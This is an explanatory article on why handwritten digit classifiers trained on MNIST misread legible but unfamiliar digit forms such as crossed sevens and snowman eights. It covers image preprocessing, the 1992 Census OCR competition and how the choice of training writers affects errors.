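# Why digit classifiers misread unfamiliar but legible handwriting

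## How a digit classifier learns and how handwritten digits vary

A handwritten digit classifier is a program that assigns an image of one handwritten numeral to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Post offices and banks have long wanted such programs to read ZIP Codes and cheque amounts, and in the late 1980s the United States Census Bureau wanted one to read its paper forms. Many digit classifiers are convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described these networks as designed for the variability of two-dimensional shapes, and compared methods of reading characters on a standard digit task.

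The usual benchmark since the 1990s has been MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of digits written by United States census staff and high school students. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (Byerly, 2020) reached 99.87% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, or 13 mistakes, using an ensemble of several networks that answer jointly. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported nine mistakes. *Efficient-CapsNet* (2021) argues that networks at this level have modelled every important aspect of MNIST, and that further gains in the score have no significant meaning.

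That may well be true of MNIST, but it isn't true of handwriting in general. A classifier that scores above 99% on this test can still misread an eight made of two stacked circles or a seven with a bar through its stem, which people read at once.

### From pixels to ten probabilities

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Software crops, shrinks and centres the image before the network receives it. The input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and includes no information about who wrote the digit or the order of the pen strokes.

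*Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) includes an appendix on MNIST that describes a digit network small enough to follow from end to end. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, and one fully connected layer.

A filter in the first convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, typically five by five. At each position on the image, the network multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, with high numbers where the image resembles the filter's pattern. One filter may respond to vertical edges, another to the end of a stroke. A layer has dozens of filters, each producing its own grid. The pooling layer then shrinks each grid, usually by keeping only the largest number in every two-by-two block, so a 28-by-28 grid becomes 14 by 14. Pooling discards some information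 about exact position, so moving a stroke one pixel to the left changes the output less.

The second convolutional layer does the same to the stack of grids from the first, so its filters respond to combinations such as a corner or a piece of a curve. After another round of pooling, the fully connected part of the network weighs all the remaining numbers together and arrives at ten scores, one for each digit. A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If z(k) is the score for digit k, then

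p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(9))).

Suppose an image gets a score of 5 for seven, 3 for one and 0 for every other digit. The formula gives seven a probability of 0.84, one a probability of 0.11, and the other eight digits about 0.006 each. The classifier's answer is seven, and its confidence, the largest of the ten probabilities, is 84%. Bigger networks go through the same steps. The comparison network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) has three convolutional layers with 256, 256 and 128 filters, followed by two fully connected layers, and also ends in a softmax over ten classes.

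### How training sets the weights

Before training, the network's weights are random, so its answers are guesses. Training requires a large set of correctly labeled images, called the training set, and a measure of how wrong an answer is. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct digit. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the image is a seven and 2.17 if it is a one. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the training set.

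Training proceeds in small steps. The program takes a batch of images, computes their average loss, and works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce that loss. Then it moves all the weights slightly in those directions and takes the next batch. The small network in the whale paper was trained for 20,000 steps with 50 images in each, or a million images in all, so it saw each training image more than fifteen times. Its final accuracy was 99.18%. A much simpler method, which compares a new image with the stored ones and takes a vote among the five most similar, reached 96.88% on the same data.

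Training adjusts the network's weights to separate the labelled sevens in the training set from the other labelled digits, and any weights that do this well are good enough. Nobody gives the network a rule that a seven has a horizontal top and a slanting stem. If none of the training sevens has a crossbar, training never adjusts the weights in response to a crossed seven, and the network's output for one is a by-product of what it learned from other shapes.

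### What a test score covers

A network could score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, so researchers report its accuracy on a separate test set that is not used to set the weights. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and no writer has digits in both. A network with a high test score can therefore read the handwriting of people it was not trained on. But these people come from the same two groups as the training writers, census staff and students, and their digits were prepared in the same way.

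A test score estimates the error on further images from the same source, and it counts each way of writing a digit in proportion to how often that source contains it. Suppose one test digit in a thousand is an eight made of two circles, so that a test set of 10,000 contains ten of them. A classifier that misreads all ten loses a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody looking at the score would notice. Suppose the same classifier, with its weights unchanged, is then used where half of all eights have this form. Eights are roughly a tenth of all digits, so about one digit in twenty is now a two-circle eight, and the classifier misreads every one of them.

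A classifier's error rate can change even when familiar digits are only modestly rearranged. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) assembled artificial five-digit ZIP Codes from the larger collection behind MNIST, using digits from a single writer for each code. A small convolutional network misread 0.83% of the MNIST test digits. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same rate in the ZIP Codes, it would misread 1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵ of the codes, or about 4.1%. It misread 3.0%. Wagstaff found a similar gap for another type of classifier and thought the mix of digits was a likely cause, since ZIP Codes contain relatively few eights and nines and some digits are harder to classify than others. Errors concentrated among a few difficult writers would also reduce the number of misread codes. Although the network did better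 than predicted here, the estimate based on its MNIST score was off by more than a quarter, even with digits from the same American collection in the same format.

In statistics, a source's distribution is the range of things it contains and how often each one appears. Out-of-distribution handwriting is legible writing of a kind that is absent from, or very rare in, a classifier's training data. Whether handwriting is out of distribution depends on the training set, not on how well it is written. A crossed seven is out of distribution for a classifier whose training writers hardly ever crossed their sevens, but ordinary for one trained on handwriting from French envelopes.

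### The forms of the ten digits

Most people first copy their digits from a model at school, and the models differ. France's education ministry issued two at once in *Modèles d'écriture scolaire* (2013). It expects each person's writing to drift from the model over a lifetime while keeping a distant link to it, and it credits that link with keeping the writing legible to everyone. Here, a form is one recognisable way of drawing a digit.

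The best-known confusion is between the one and the seven. Many people write the one as a plain vertical line. Others add a short flag at the top left, and in parts of Europe the flag grows into an upstroke that starts nearly at the baseline, making two long strokes that meet in a peak. A plain seven also has two strokes, which meet at the top right. The two digits differ only in the angle and length of the first stroke, and both vary a good deal in quick writing. A crossbar through the stem of the seven helps distinguish it from the one. Most people in continental Europe add the bar, which schools in France, Italy, Germany, Poland and Russia teach, and some writers in Britain, Australia and the Americas do too. In Japan, Korea and China the seven usually has no bar and begins with a small downward tick at the upper left. Some Taiwanese writers use two bars.

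How closely a handwritten four resembles a nine depends largely on whether the top of each digit is closed. In a closed four, a slanting stroke meets the top of the stem and encloses a triangle. An open four has a gap at the top, like the four on a digital clock. A nine is a loop on a stem that either runs straight down to the baseline or, in parts of Europe, curves into a hook like that of a handwritten g. A closed four with rounded corners looks like a straight-stemmed nine except for the short piece of crossbar to the right of the stem, which some writers omit. An open four is easier to tell from a nine, unless the writer leaves the nine's loop open. In China, southern Taiwan and South Korea, some people put the loop of the nine on the right of the stem, like a capital P.

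An eight can be a single stroke that starts as an S and returns to the top, crossing itself in the middle. It can also be two separate circles, one on top of the other, which English speakers call a snowman. *Ecriture des chiffres*, a French school's handout for parents, warns that an eight is not two stacked circles, and an English-language *Number Writing Parent Letter* marks snowman eights as wrong. Two handouts cannot show how common the form is, but they suggest that some children write eights this way.

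The other digits vary too. Some writers put a slash or a dot in the zero, loop the foot of the two or give the three a flat top. In Taiwan, the vertical stroke of the five may extend upward into a long stem. A six can have a straight back, like the letter b. Many Americans also set its bowl well to the right of the upstroke, which can make it identical to the way some Europeans write a four.

Forensic document examiners have counted such habits, because a rare one helps to identify a writer. Kelly (2002), in *Habits Observed In Naturally Written Numbers*, collected pages of numbers from 200 people and calculated what share used the snowman eight and the crossed seven. Vastrick, Schuetzner and Osborn (2018), in *Measuring the Frequency Occurrence of Handwritten Numerals*, measured how often such features occurred in 849 specimens chosen to match the demographics of the adult population of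 the United States. They began with 32 features of numerals and kept the 25 that examiners could identify unambiguously.

Groups of writers also differ in ways too slight to count as separate forms of a digit. In *Geometric Morphometric and Pattern Discrimination of Handwritten Numeral Characters*, Wan Mohd Taufek, Pritam and colleagues (2024) compared the digits of 390 Malaysian adults, 130 each of Malay, Chinese and Indian background. They marked corresponding points on every specimen, removed differences in position, size and rotation, and tested whether the remaining shapes differed between groups. The shapes of 2 to 9 differed slightly, with much in common between the groups, while those of 0 and 1 showed no significant difference. Each group had attended its own type of primary school, so the data cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of home language or culture. The method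 needs the same points on every specimen, so it detects shifts in a shared shape far better than an added stroke such as a crossbar.

### Unfamiliar, ambiguous, damaged and doctored digits

A classifier can misread a digit for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar forms, and a list of its errors usually mixes those errors with the ones that unfamiliar forms cause.

Some digits are ambiguous on their own. Wagstaff shows a five-digit number whose last digit could be a five or a nine. It remains undecidable when shown beside digits from four other people. When the other digits come from the same writer and include a clear nine with a different shape, the last digit is more likely a five, which is its label. The single image does not contain enough information to decide, so a person who sees only that image will do no better than a machine.

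In a damaged image, the writer made a clear digit, but a faint scan, a blot, or a crop that cut off the top later removed part of it. In an altered image, someone has changed the pixels on purpose to make a particular model answer wrongly, often so faintly that a person sees no change. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples.

When a digit is written in an unfamiliar but legible form, the image is complete, nobody has tampered with it, and people agree on which digit it shows. A classifier's misreading of it is therefore more puzzling than an error on an incomplete, altered or ambiguous image.

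Legible digits are not always easy to separate from ambiguous ones. A one with a long upstroke may be clear to a reader in Germany but doubtful to a reader in Ohio, and an American six that looks like a European four can't be identified without knowing who wrote it. A workable test is whether readers who see only the image agree on the digit. The *Number Writing Parent Letter* gives parents a similar test, asking whether someone who is neither a teacher nor a parent would recognise the number. The snowman eight easily passes that test, although the letter marks it as wrong.

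## How scanning and resizing change a digit before it is classified

A network trained on MNIST can fail on new handwriting for two different reasons. The writer may use a form that is rare in MNIST, or the preprocessing software may have cropped, resized, centred or shaded the image differently from how MNIST's makers did. The two failures look alike to an observer, who sees only a legible digit and a wrong answer. In several documented cases, though, most of the errors disappeared once the new images and the training images matched in size or stroke width.

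### From a scan to a 28-by-28 image

MNIST's digits come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published them as scans of 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel is either ink or paper. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions. They then placed it in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels, with the digit's centre of mass in the middle.

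Scaling removes differences in size between writers, so a large eight and a small one both end up 20 pixels tall. But it also means that one long stroke can shrink the rest of the digit. If the body of a five is 30 pixels tall and the writer extends its vertical stroke 15 pixels above it, as some people in Taiwan do, the whole digit is 45 pixels tall. Scaling it to 20 pixels leaves about 13 for the body, compared with 20 in an ordinary five.

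Shrinking the digit turns the edges of its strokes grey. If a digit 60 pixels tall is reduced to 20, each new pixel covers a block of three by three old ones. When five of those nine are ink, the new pixel gets five ninths of the full value, or 142 on a scale where 0 is paper and 255 is solid ink. Strokes also get thinner by the same factor as the digit shrinks, so a line six pixels thick becomes two pixels thick if the digit was 60 pixels tall, but one pixel thick if it was 120. Large digits written with a fine pen therefore end up with very thin strokes.

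### Two ways to centre a nine

The centre of mass is the average position of the ink. An alternative is to centre the digit by its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. Burges and Cortes did this in their first experiments with the digits, but LeCun used the centre of mass in the version he later put online.

Take a nine made of a loop 10 pixels across above a stem 10 pixels long, drawn in a line of even thickness. The loop contains about 31.4 units of ink (its circumference), centred 5 pixels below the top of the digit. The stem contains 10 units, centred 15 pixels below the top. The centre of mass is at a depth of

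(31.4 × 5 + 10 × 15) / (31.4 + 10) = 7.4 pixels.

The middle of the bounding box is at 10, so a program that centres the box puts this nine 2.6 pixels higher in the frame than the MNIST procedure would, an error of 13% of the digit's height. Sevens are top-heavy too. A plain seven with a top stroke 12 pixels wide and a stem that slants 8 pixels to the left on its way down ends up 3.6 pixels too high. An 8-pixel crossbar halfway down the stem reduces the error to 2.9 pixels.

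An eight made of two circles behaves differently. Let the upper circle be a pixels across and the lower one b. Their ink is in proportion to a and b, and their centres are at depths a/2 and a + b/2. The centre of mass is at

(a × a/2 + b × (a + b/2)) / (a + b) = (a + b)/2,

which is exactly the middle of the bounding box, whatever the sizes of the circles. Vertical centring therefore can't explain why a network misreads a snowman eight. Stroke thickness still could. If the upper circle measures 6 pixels across on the outside and the line is 3 pixels thick, the hole closes up and the top of the eight becomes a blob.

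### What the published description left out

No complete record of these steps survives, and the original description is too short to rebuild MNIST from. It omits how to crop the scans, which stray specks to ignore, how to fit a tall rectangle into a square box, and how to round the centre of mass to a whole pixel.

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the missing steps by trial and comparison. They began with a resampling routine from an old program library, which calculates exactly how much of each old pixel falls inside each new one. Their first reconstruction behaved much like MNIST in experiments, but they couldn't reliably pair its images with the originals. They found a few pairs, such as the lightest zero in each set, and adjusted the centring and resampling until the grey edge pixels matched. They could then pair most of the training set by computer, study the worst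 matches and correct the cropping.

The final version, QMNIST, is very close to the original MNIST. Of its 60,000 training images, 59,853 align with their MNIST counterparts. The other 147 are shifted by one pixel because a tiny difference in the centre of mass changed how it was rounded. Apart from those shifts, no pixel differs by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A convolutional network trained on MNIST misread 0.82% of the MNIST test images and 0.81% of the same digits in QMNIST.

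The work also uncovered undocumented quirks. A factor of 0.99 in the old code leaves a faint repeating pattern inside thick strokes, and MNIST has more pixels with the value 128 than any simple procedure would produce. These details seem to matter little, since even the first reconstruction did well. A rounding error in the centring matters more. It leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel from the true centre of its frame, and Yadav and Bottou report that networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the MNIST test set.

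Other programmers have interpreted the same short recipe differently. *Preprocess NIST SD19*, a conversion program on GitHub, first cuts out the smallest square that is centred on the digit's centre of mass and contains the whole digit, then shrinks that square to 20 by 20 pixels, although its documentation describes its operations as exactly those used to make MNIST. In the nine above, the foot of the stem is 12.6 pixels below the centre of mass, so each side of the square is 25.2 pixels long. After shrinking, the nine is 16 pixels tall, while a snowman eight is still 20.

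Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) deliberately changed the MNIST procedure in *EMNIST*. They blurred each NIST scan slightly, cropped it, added a narrow border and shrank the result directly to 28 by 28 pixels, so that the digit fills most of the frame. When they trained and tested identical networks on each version, accuracy was higher on the new one at every network size. They had also picked a slightly different set of digits, but doubted that this explained such a consistent gain. MNIST-trained networks have therefore learned a format that is not the easiest one to read.

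### Why a small shift can matter

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, but its output usually still depends on where a digit lies. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fully connected layers that follow the filters, which have a separate weight for each position. If the digit moves, its features are multiplied by weights that training adjusted for other parts of the image. Pooling helps only in part because its windows are fixed. With two-by-two-pixel windows, a two-pixel shift moves the pattern by exactly one window, but a one-pixel shift regroups the pixels and changes the result.

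Misalignment also causes errors in simple methods that compare a new image with stored ones. In a results table kept by LeCun and colleagues, one such classifier misread 1.73% of the MNIST test digits. Allowing for shifts of one pixel cut this to 1.33%, and allowing for two pixels cut it to 1.22%. So even on MNIST, better alignment removed more than a quarter of this method's errors.

How much a change in the input increases a model's error also depends on the model. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, moved simple artificial data in different directions and found that a model's error varied strongly with the direction, peaking where the model was most sensitive. The effect of a 2.6-pixel error therefore has to be measured on the network in question.

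### Digits drawn on a screen or photographed with a phone

The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes testing an MNIST-trained network on digits drawn on an iPad. The network had great difficulty with the raw drawings, but read about 90% of them correctly after they were scaled and centred as in MNIST. The remaining visible difference was that the lines were much thinner than in MNIST. After a program thickened the strokes to match, a network misread only two of 60 digits. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. Still, most of the failures disappeared without the writer changing the shape of any digit.

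A classifier can read touchscreen writing accurately when trained on it. In *Open Source Dataset and Deep Learning Models for Online Digit Gesture Recognition*, Corr, Silvestre and Bleakley (2017) collected about 20,000 digits that 260 people had drawn on a phone with a finger or thumb. They considered these digits more variable than pen writing and more often badly formed. A small convolutional network trained on part of the collection still read 98.5% of the test digits correctly.

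Phone photographs add another problem because the paper is never perfectly white. In *How can I predict my own Handwritten digit?*, a question on a programming forum, a user reports that a network that worked on MNIST classified photographs of a 1, a 0 and an 8 all as 3. The person who replied suggested background noise as the cause.

A rough calculation shows that a grey background can contribute more to the network's input than the digit does. Suppose the paper in a photograph has a brightness of 200 out of 255 and the ink 60. MNIST stores ink as high numbers, so the program reverses the scale, which gives the ink 195 and the paper 55. If the digit covers 100 of the 784 pixels, the ink adds up to 19,500 and the paper to 37,620, almost twice as much. In an MNIST image the paper would add up to zero. A program that calculates the digit's centre of mass from these numbers will therefore get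 a point closer to the middle of the photograph than to the middle of the digit.

The usual fix is to set a brightness threshold and count any pixel darker than that as ink. A single threshold fails when a shadow falls across the page, so adaptive thresholding compares each pixel with its surroundings instead. Aung, Htet and colleagues (2026), in *BHDD*, needed adaptive thresholding for a collection of Burmese digits, most of which they photographed with phones. Lighting, angle and camera quality varied so much that they built an app that let contributors adjust the settings and retake a picture until the extracted digits looked clean. Even so, they had to collect many more sheets than they used. Election workers in Indonesia faced similar conditions when they photographed vote tallies in 2024.

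### Telling preparation from style

Bringing digits closer to the MNIST format does not always reduce a classifier's error. In *On the Brittleness of Handwritten Digit Recognition Models*, Seewald (2012) tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST on digits collected from students at a lecture and converted to the MNIST format. Correcting the digits' grey levels to be closer to MNIST's cut the network's error by almost a third, although the corrected digits looked less like MNIST to the eye. The students' digits also differed from MNIST by 12.5% in their ratio of width to height, and correcting that as well pushed the error almost back to its original level.

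Seewald calls these observations anecdotes and offers no explanation for them. The grey-level correction strengthened faint pixels, which in effect thickens strokes, so it may have helped for the same reason as the thicker lines on the iPad digits. The second result is harder to explain, but it shows that the corrections interact, and that neither judging digits by eye nor matching a single average reliably predicts what a network will read well. Even after the helpful correction, the network misread far more of the students' digits than of MNIST's. Seewald suspected that undocumented preprocessing might be one cause.

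A more reliable way to tell the causes apart is to reproduce MNIST's preparation exactly and see what error remains. To check the reproduction, researchers can run the original NIST scans through the program that will prepare the new images, then test a network trained on MNIST on the results. The writers and forms are the same as in MNIST, so any extra errors must come from the program. QMNIST passes this test, with an error rate of 0.81% against 0.82% for MNIST.

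The scans alone can't reveal a fault in the camera or the pen. Detecting one requires the new writers to produce some digits in familiar forms with the same equipment. *Kannada-MNIST* (2019) describes a check of this kind on numerals from Kannada, an Indian language whose zero has the same shape as the Western one. A network that scored 99.4% on the MNIST test set read 95% of 128 Kannada zeros correctly. This result rules out a large fault in the preparation, but half a dozen misread zeros are too few to show whether a smaller fault remained.

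The last step is to compare error rates for different forms of the same digit. Suppose the same people write plain and crossed sevens on the same sheet, and the network misreads 2% of the plain ones and 30% of the crossed ones. Poor lighting or a wrong scale would affect both, so most of the difference must come from the crossbar. Some of it may still arise during image preparation, because an extra stroke can change the scale and position of the whole digit.

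*Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks* (Grabowski, 2023) describes much of this sequence for capital letters that students wrote in a table on an exam paper. A network that read 89% of the test letters in its own dataset read only 44% of the students' letters. The students had not filled the table cells, so their letters came out too small after cropping. Adding shrunken copies of letters to the training set raised accuracy to 82%. A different cropping program then got the size right but left more of the table's printed lines in the images, and accuracy fell to about 65%.

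Finally, Grabowski trained a new network on letters from the dataset, pasted into scans of the empty table at varied sizes and positions and with thinner strokes. It correctly read 85% of the letters it detected. Some errors involved crossed-out letters or pairs such as O and 0, which look the same in the dataset. Others involved F, which some students wrote like a T with a second bar across the middle, a shape missing from the training data.

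## Whose handwriting is in the training set

Preparing an image exactly as MNIST's makers did can't help a network recognize a form of a digit that none of its training writers used. An early measurement of how much the choice of writers matters came in 1992, before MNIST existed, when NIST gave competitors one population's handwriting for training and tested their systems on another's.

### The Census conference of 1992

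For almost three decades the United States Census Bureau had heard claims that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s it asked NIST to help test these claims, and after the 1990 census the two agencies decided to hold a conference on the state of the art. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) describes the competition that followed. Optical character recognition, or OCR, converts images of characters into text. Twenty-nine groups from North America and Europe took part, and 26 of them returned answers, from more than 45 systems.

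Competitors first received Special Database 3 (SD3), which contains over 300,000 images of single digits and letters. The images came from forms that 2,100 of the Census Bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers filled in and returned. Those who replied were clearly more motivated than the 1,300 who didn't. The test images, Test Data 1 (TD1), came from 500 high school students, who filled in similar forms as a short exercise in class. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of ordinary people filling in a census form.

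About half of the systems misread fewer than 5% of the TD1 digits. The best, trained on a very large private collection, misread 1.6%, about the same share as a person who read some of the same digits. The next best misread 3.2% and the worst 20.7%. Competitors ran the test unsupervised at their own sites.

They could train on SD3, their own data or both. Systems trained on SD3 alone generally did worse on the students' digits than systems trained on more, but there were exceptions. The German company AEG used only SD3 and misread 3.4%, while Recognition Equipment, an American firm, used 245,000 digits of its own and none from NIST, and misread 4.0%. The systems also differed in method, which matters a great deal. Soon after the conference, NIST cut its own system's error from 7.7% to 5.0%, mainly by refining its existing method.

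Two companies made a fairer comparison by changing the training data of a single system. AEG repeated the test with its own collection in place of SD3, and its error fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. Kodak's first system, trained on 180,000 SD3 digits, had an error of 4.7%. Kodak concluded from the results that it needed sevens with crossbars, and when it added 2,310 of them and changed nothing else, the error fell to 4.1%.

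The added sevens made up only 1.3% of Kodak's enlarged training set. The improvement amounts to about 390 of TD1's 58,646 digits, or roughly one seven in fifteen if a tenth of the test digits were sevens. This is a net change and may include other digits that the first system had confused with sevens, but it suggests that a fair number of the students crossed their sevens.

Every participant who had trained on SD3 believed that a better training set would have lowered the error, and Wilkinson and colleagues agreed that SD3's digits were not varied enough. Some participants proposed changes to future competitions. One was to hold separate tests on writing from the same source as the training data and on writing from elsewhere, because both situations arise in practice. Another was to tell competitors which part of the country or the world the writers came from, so that they could allow for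 "Handwriting Dialects". The organisers' only recommendation to prospective buyers was to test a system thoroughly on their own material.

### Grother's four error rates

One participant had suggested measuring the difference between the two collections directly. In *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, Grother (1993) took 500 writers from each collection and divided them into ten blocks of 50. He trained a classifier on nine blocks, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every block had been tested. To compare the collections, he trained the classifier on 450 writers from one and tested it on all ten blocks of the other. No test included writers whose handwriting had been used to train that classifier.

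Each image had 1,024 pixels, each either ink or paper. Grother calculated the average image and then the main patterns in how individual digits differed from it, a technique now usually called principal component analysis. One such pattern might be a lean to the right. He kept the 48 strongest patterns and described each digit with 48 numbers, each measuring how much of one pattern it contained.

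To classify a new digit, the program measures its distance d from every training digit, using these 48 numbers. Each training digit then votes for its own class with a weight of

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ is 3, and the class with the highest total wins. A training digit at distance 3 gets a vote of 0.61 and one at distance 9 a vote of 0.011, so a single close match outweighs fifty distant ones. A few stored crossed sevens can therefore be enough for the program to recognise another, whereas neural networks, as Grother noted, tend to handle such rare patterns poorly.

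These are the average error rates on digits:

| Training writers | Tested on census staff (SD3) | Tested on students (TD1) |
|---|---|---|
| 450 census staff (SD3) | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students (TD1) | 3.5% | 3.8% |

When trained on staff digits, the classifier made four times as many errors on students as on other staff. After training on the students, it read both groups about equally well, with error rates of 3.5% and 3.8%, a gap small enough to be chance. Grother took this to mean that the students' digits cover the range of the staff's and also include shapes with no close match among the staff's digits. His example was the crossed seven, which he said was far more common in TD1.

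Comparing the figures within each column complicates this explanation, because training on the other group roughly doubled the error in both cases. The error on the staff's digits rose from 1.7% to 3.5% when the classifier was trained on students instead of staff, and the error on the students' digits rose from 3.8% to 6.8% when it was trained on staff instead of students. If the students' digits had fully covered the staff's, training on them should have raised the error much less. One possible reason for the increase is that the 450 students wrote their digits in a wider range of shapes, which left fewer training examples close to any particular staff digit. Much of the asymmetry between the rows arises because the students' digits were harder to classify regardless of the training group.

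Grother also compared the collections without relying on a classifier's errors. He added up the variance of all the pixels, which measures how much the images in a collection differ from their average. The total was 576 for SD3 and 637 for TD1, 11% more. But pixel variance is a poor guide to difficulty. The staff's capital letters varied more than the students' (734 against 650), yet the classifier made fewer errors when trained and tested on staff than when trained and tested on students.

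Another calculation compared the two groups' versions of each digit, on a scale where 100 means identical distributions. The eights were the most alike, at 75, and the sixes the least, at 45. The fours (50) and twos (52) also differed more than the sevens (56), so crossbars are unlikely to be the only thing that set the students apart. The scores are rough because the formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, an assumption Grother acknowledged is wrong for black-and-white images.

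### Other differences between the collections

Grother called it "only a possible conclusion" that the writers caused the gap, partly because NIST had used different software to cut the two sets of forms into single characters.

*Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, 1992) reports that the older program, used for SD3, failed on 11.2% of the characters. It couldn't separate characters that touched, and it tended to split a character with a vertical gap in it, as a four might have if its crossbar stops short of the stem. NIST had a newer program by the time it processed the students' forms. Of the 65,000 digits that 500 forms can hold, 53,449 (82%) remained from Grother's 500 census workers after people had checked the results, and 58,646 (90%) remained from the students. If the lost digits were mostly awkward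 ones, SD3 makes its writers' handwriting look neater than it was.

A rough calculation suggests that the lost digits could explain much of the difference in difficulty, and conceivably all of it. The classifier misread about 910 of the staff's digits, an error rate of 1.7%. If SD3 had been as large as TD1 and just as hard, with an error rate of 3.8%, the classifier would have misread about 2,230. The other 1,320 errors would have had to come from the 5,200 extra digits, an error rate of one in four. That is high but not absurd for digits that the software had failed to cut out properly. The lost digits may also explain part of the shortage of crossed sevens, since a long crossbar can touch the next digit.

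NIST also checked the labels in different ways. For SD3, one laboratory worker looked at every image, which took about six months. For TD1, a recognition program sorted the images first, and people then looked at screens of up to 1,024 images with the same label and marked any that didn't belong. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist warned that this setting influences the checker, who may accept a doubtful nine on a screen full of fours. If a wrong label remains, a correct reading is scored as an error. They did not measure how often this happened.

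The classifier may have put the students at a disadvantage. Grother found that 43 patterns captured 75% of the variance in the staff's digits, but the students' digits needed 70. He kept 48 for both, which discarded more of the variation among the students' digits. He thought using many more patterns might make the two collections equally easy to read.

The letters on the same forms further weaken the case against the census staff. For capitals, training on staff gave an error of 14.2% on staff and 19.4% on students, while training on students gave 19.3% on staff and 16.5% on students. Neither collection generalized better, and the same was true of small letters. If the students were simply a more varied group of writers, training on their letters should have generalized better too. The letters don't settle the question, since a habit such as crossing sevens affects only digits, but they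 rule out the idea that SD3's writers were uniform in everything.

Kodak's result is the best evidence that a missing form causes errors, because the company changed only the number of crossed sevens in the training data. Grother found a broader effect across digits, capitals and small letters, with the classifier doing worse on each group of writers when it was trained on the other group's collection. But his experiment can't separate the effect of the writers from that of the software that cut out their characters.

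### What MNIST repaired and what it left out

The makers of MNIST dealt with the mismatch by mixing the two groups. The training set has 30,000 digits from the census staff and 30,000 from the students, and the standard test set has 5,000 from each. Wagstaff counts 539 writers on the training side and 535 on the test side. Yadav and Bottou recount that the 500 students were split evenly between the two sides. That leaves only about 290 census workers who supplied training digits.

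The mixture made the benchmark a fairer way to compare methods. In 1992, a poor score could result from either a weak method or training data from the wrong writers. With MNIST, everyone trains on the same mix of writers that the test contains, including any students who crossed their sevens.

But participants at the conference had asked for two tests, and MNIST provides only the one on writing from the same source. Its single score can also hide large differences between groups. On an even mixture of staff and student digits, Grother's classifier would have misread about 4.3% after training on staff and 3.7% after training on students. These averages are close, but the first combines error rates of 1.7% on one group and 6.8% on the other. For years researchers couldn't break down an MNIST score by group, because the published images didn't identify their writers. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction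 restored the writers' identities, but in December 2025 Wagstaff still called it an open question whether some writers are harder to read than others.

MNIST still covers a narrow range of writers. The census staff worked in many parts of the United States, but the students all came from Maryland. NIST collected no samples abroad, and neither group included young children, some of whom draw an 8 as two stacked circles. Unlike someone scribbling a postcode on a parcel, the writers printed their digits in boxes on a form, copying numbers they had been given.

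The number of writers matters as well as their background. People tend to stick to their own way of drawing a digit, so MNIST's roughly 6,000 training sevens, about 11 from each writer, record the habits of only 539 people. Suppose one person in 500 uses a certain form of seven. Even if NIST had picked the 539 writers at random from the whole population, the probability that none of them used it would be

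(1 − 1/500)⁵³⁹ = 0.34,

or about one in three. If 6,000 different people had written one seven each, it would be less than one in 100,000. Collecting more digits from the same writers does very little to fill such gaps.

### What is known about the writers

If certain kinds of people write digits in certain forms, a dataset's makers could recruit those people to make sure the forms are included. Most digit collections record nothing about their writers that would help identify such links. Beaulac and Rosenthal (2020), in *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics*, asked 97 people to write every digit 14 times with the same kind of pen. They also recorded each person's age, sex, height, handedness, education, language at primary school and usual way of writing. They did not adjust the size or slant of the digits, since these might be personal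 habits too.

Individual habits showed strongly in people's digits. A committee of 25 convolutional networks, trained on ten copies of each digit from each of 97 writers, identified the writer of a single new digit 62% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

Predicting the characteristics of people not in the training data went much worse. The committee got the language of schooling right for 76% of the images, but 77% of the writers had gone to school in French, so always answering "French" would have done about as well. It got handedness right for 83%, but 87% of the writers were right-handed. Beaulac and Rosenthal still suspect that handwriting faintly reflects language of schooling, handedness and education, because the committee did better than a single network. However, when most writers belong to one category, a classifier can also improve by choosing that category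 more often.

The sample was too small and uneven to show that schooling has no effect on how people draw their digits. The pandemic cut recruitment short, the writers were not a random selection, and only six had learned to write in a language other than French or English. The experiment does suggest that balancing a dataset by age or handedness would be an unreliable way to find missing forms. Looking at the digits themselves is more direct. For example, among four writers whom Beaulac and Rosenthal chose for their contrasting styles, two wrote open fours and two wrote closed ones.

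When Beaulac and Rosenthal also gave a single network the writer's identity along with the image, its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, which removed a quarter of its errors. But the network can use this information only for people whose writing it was trained on.

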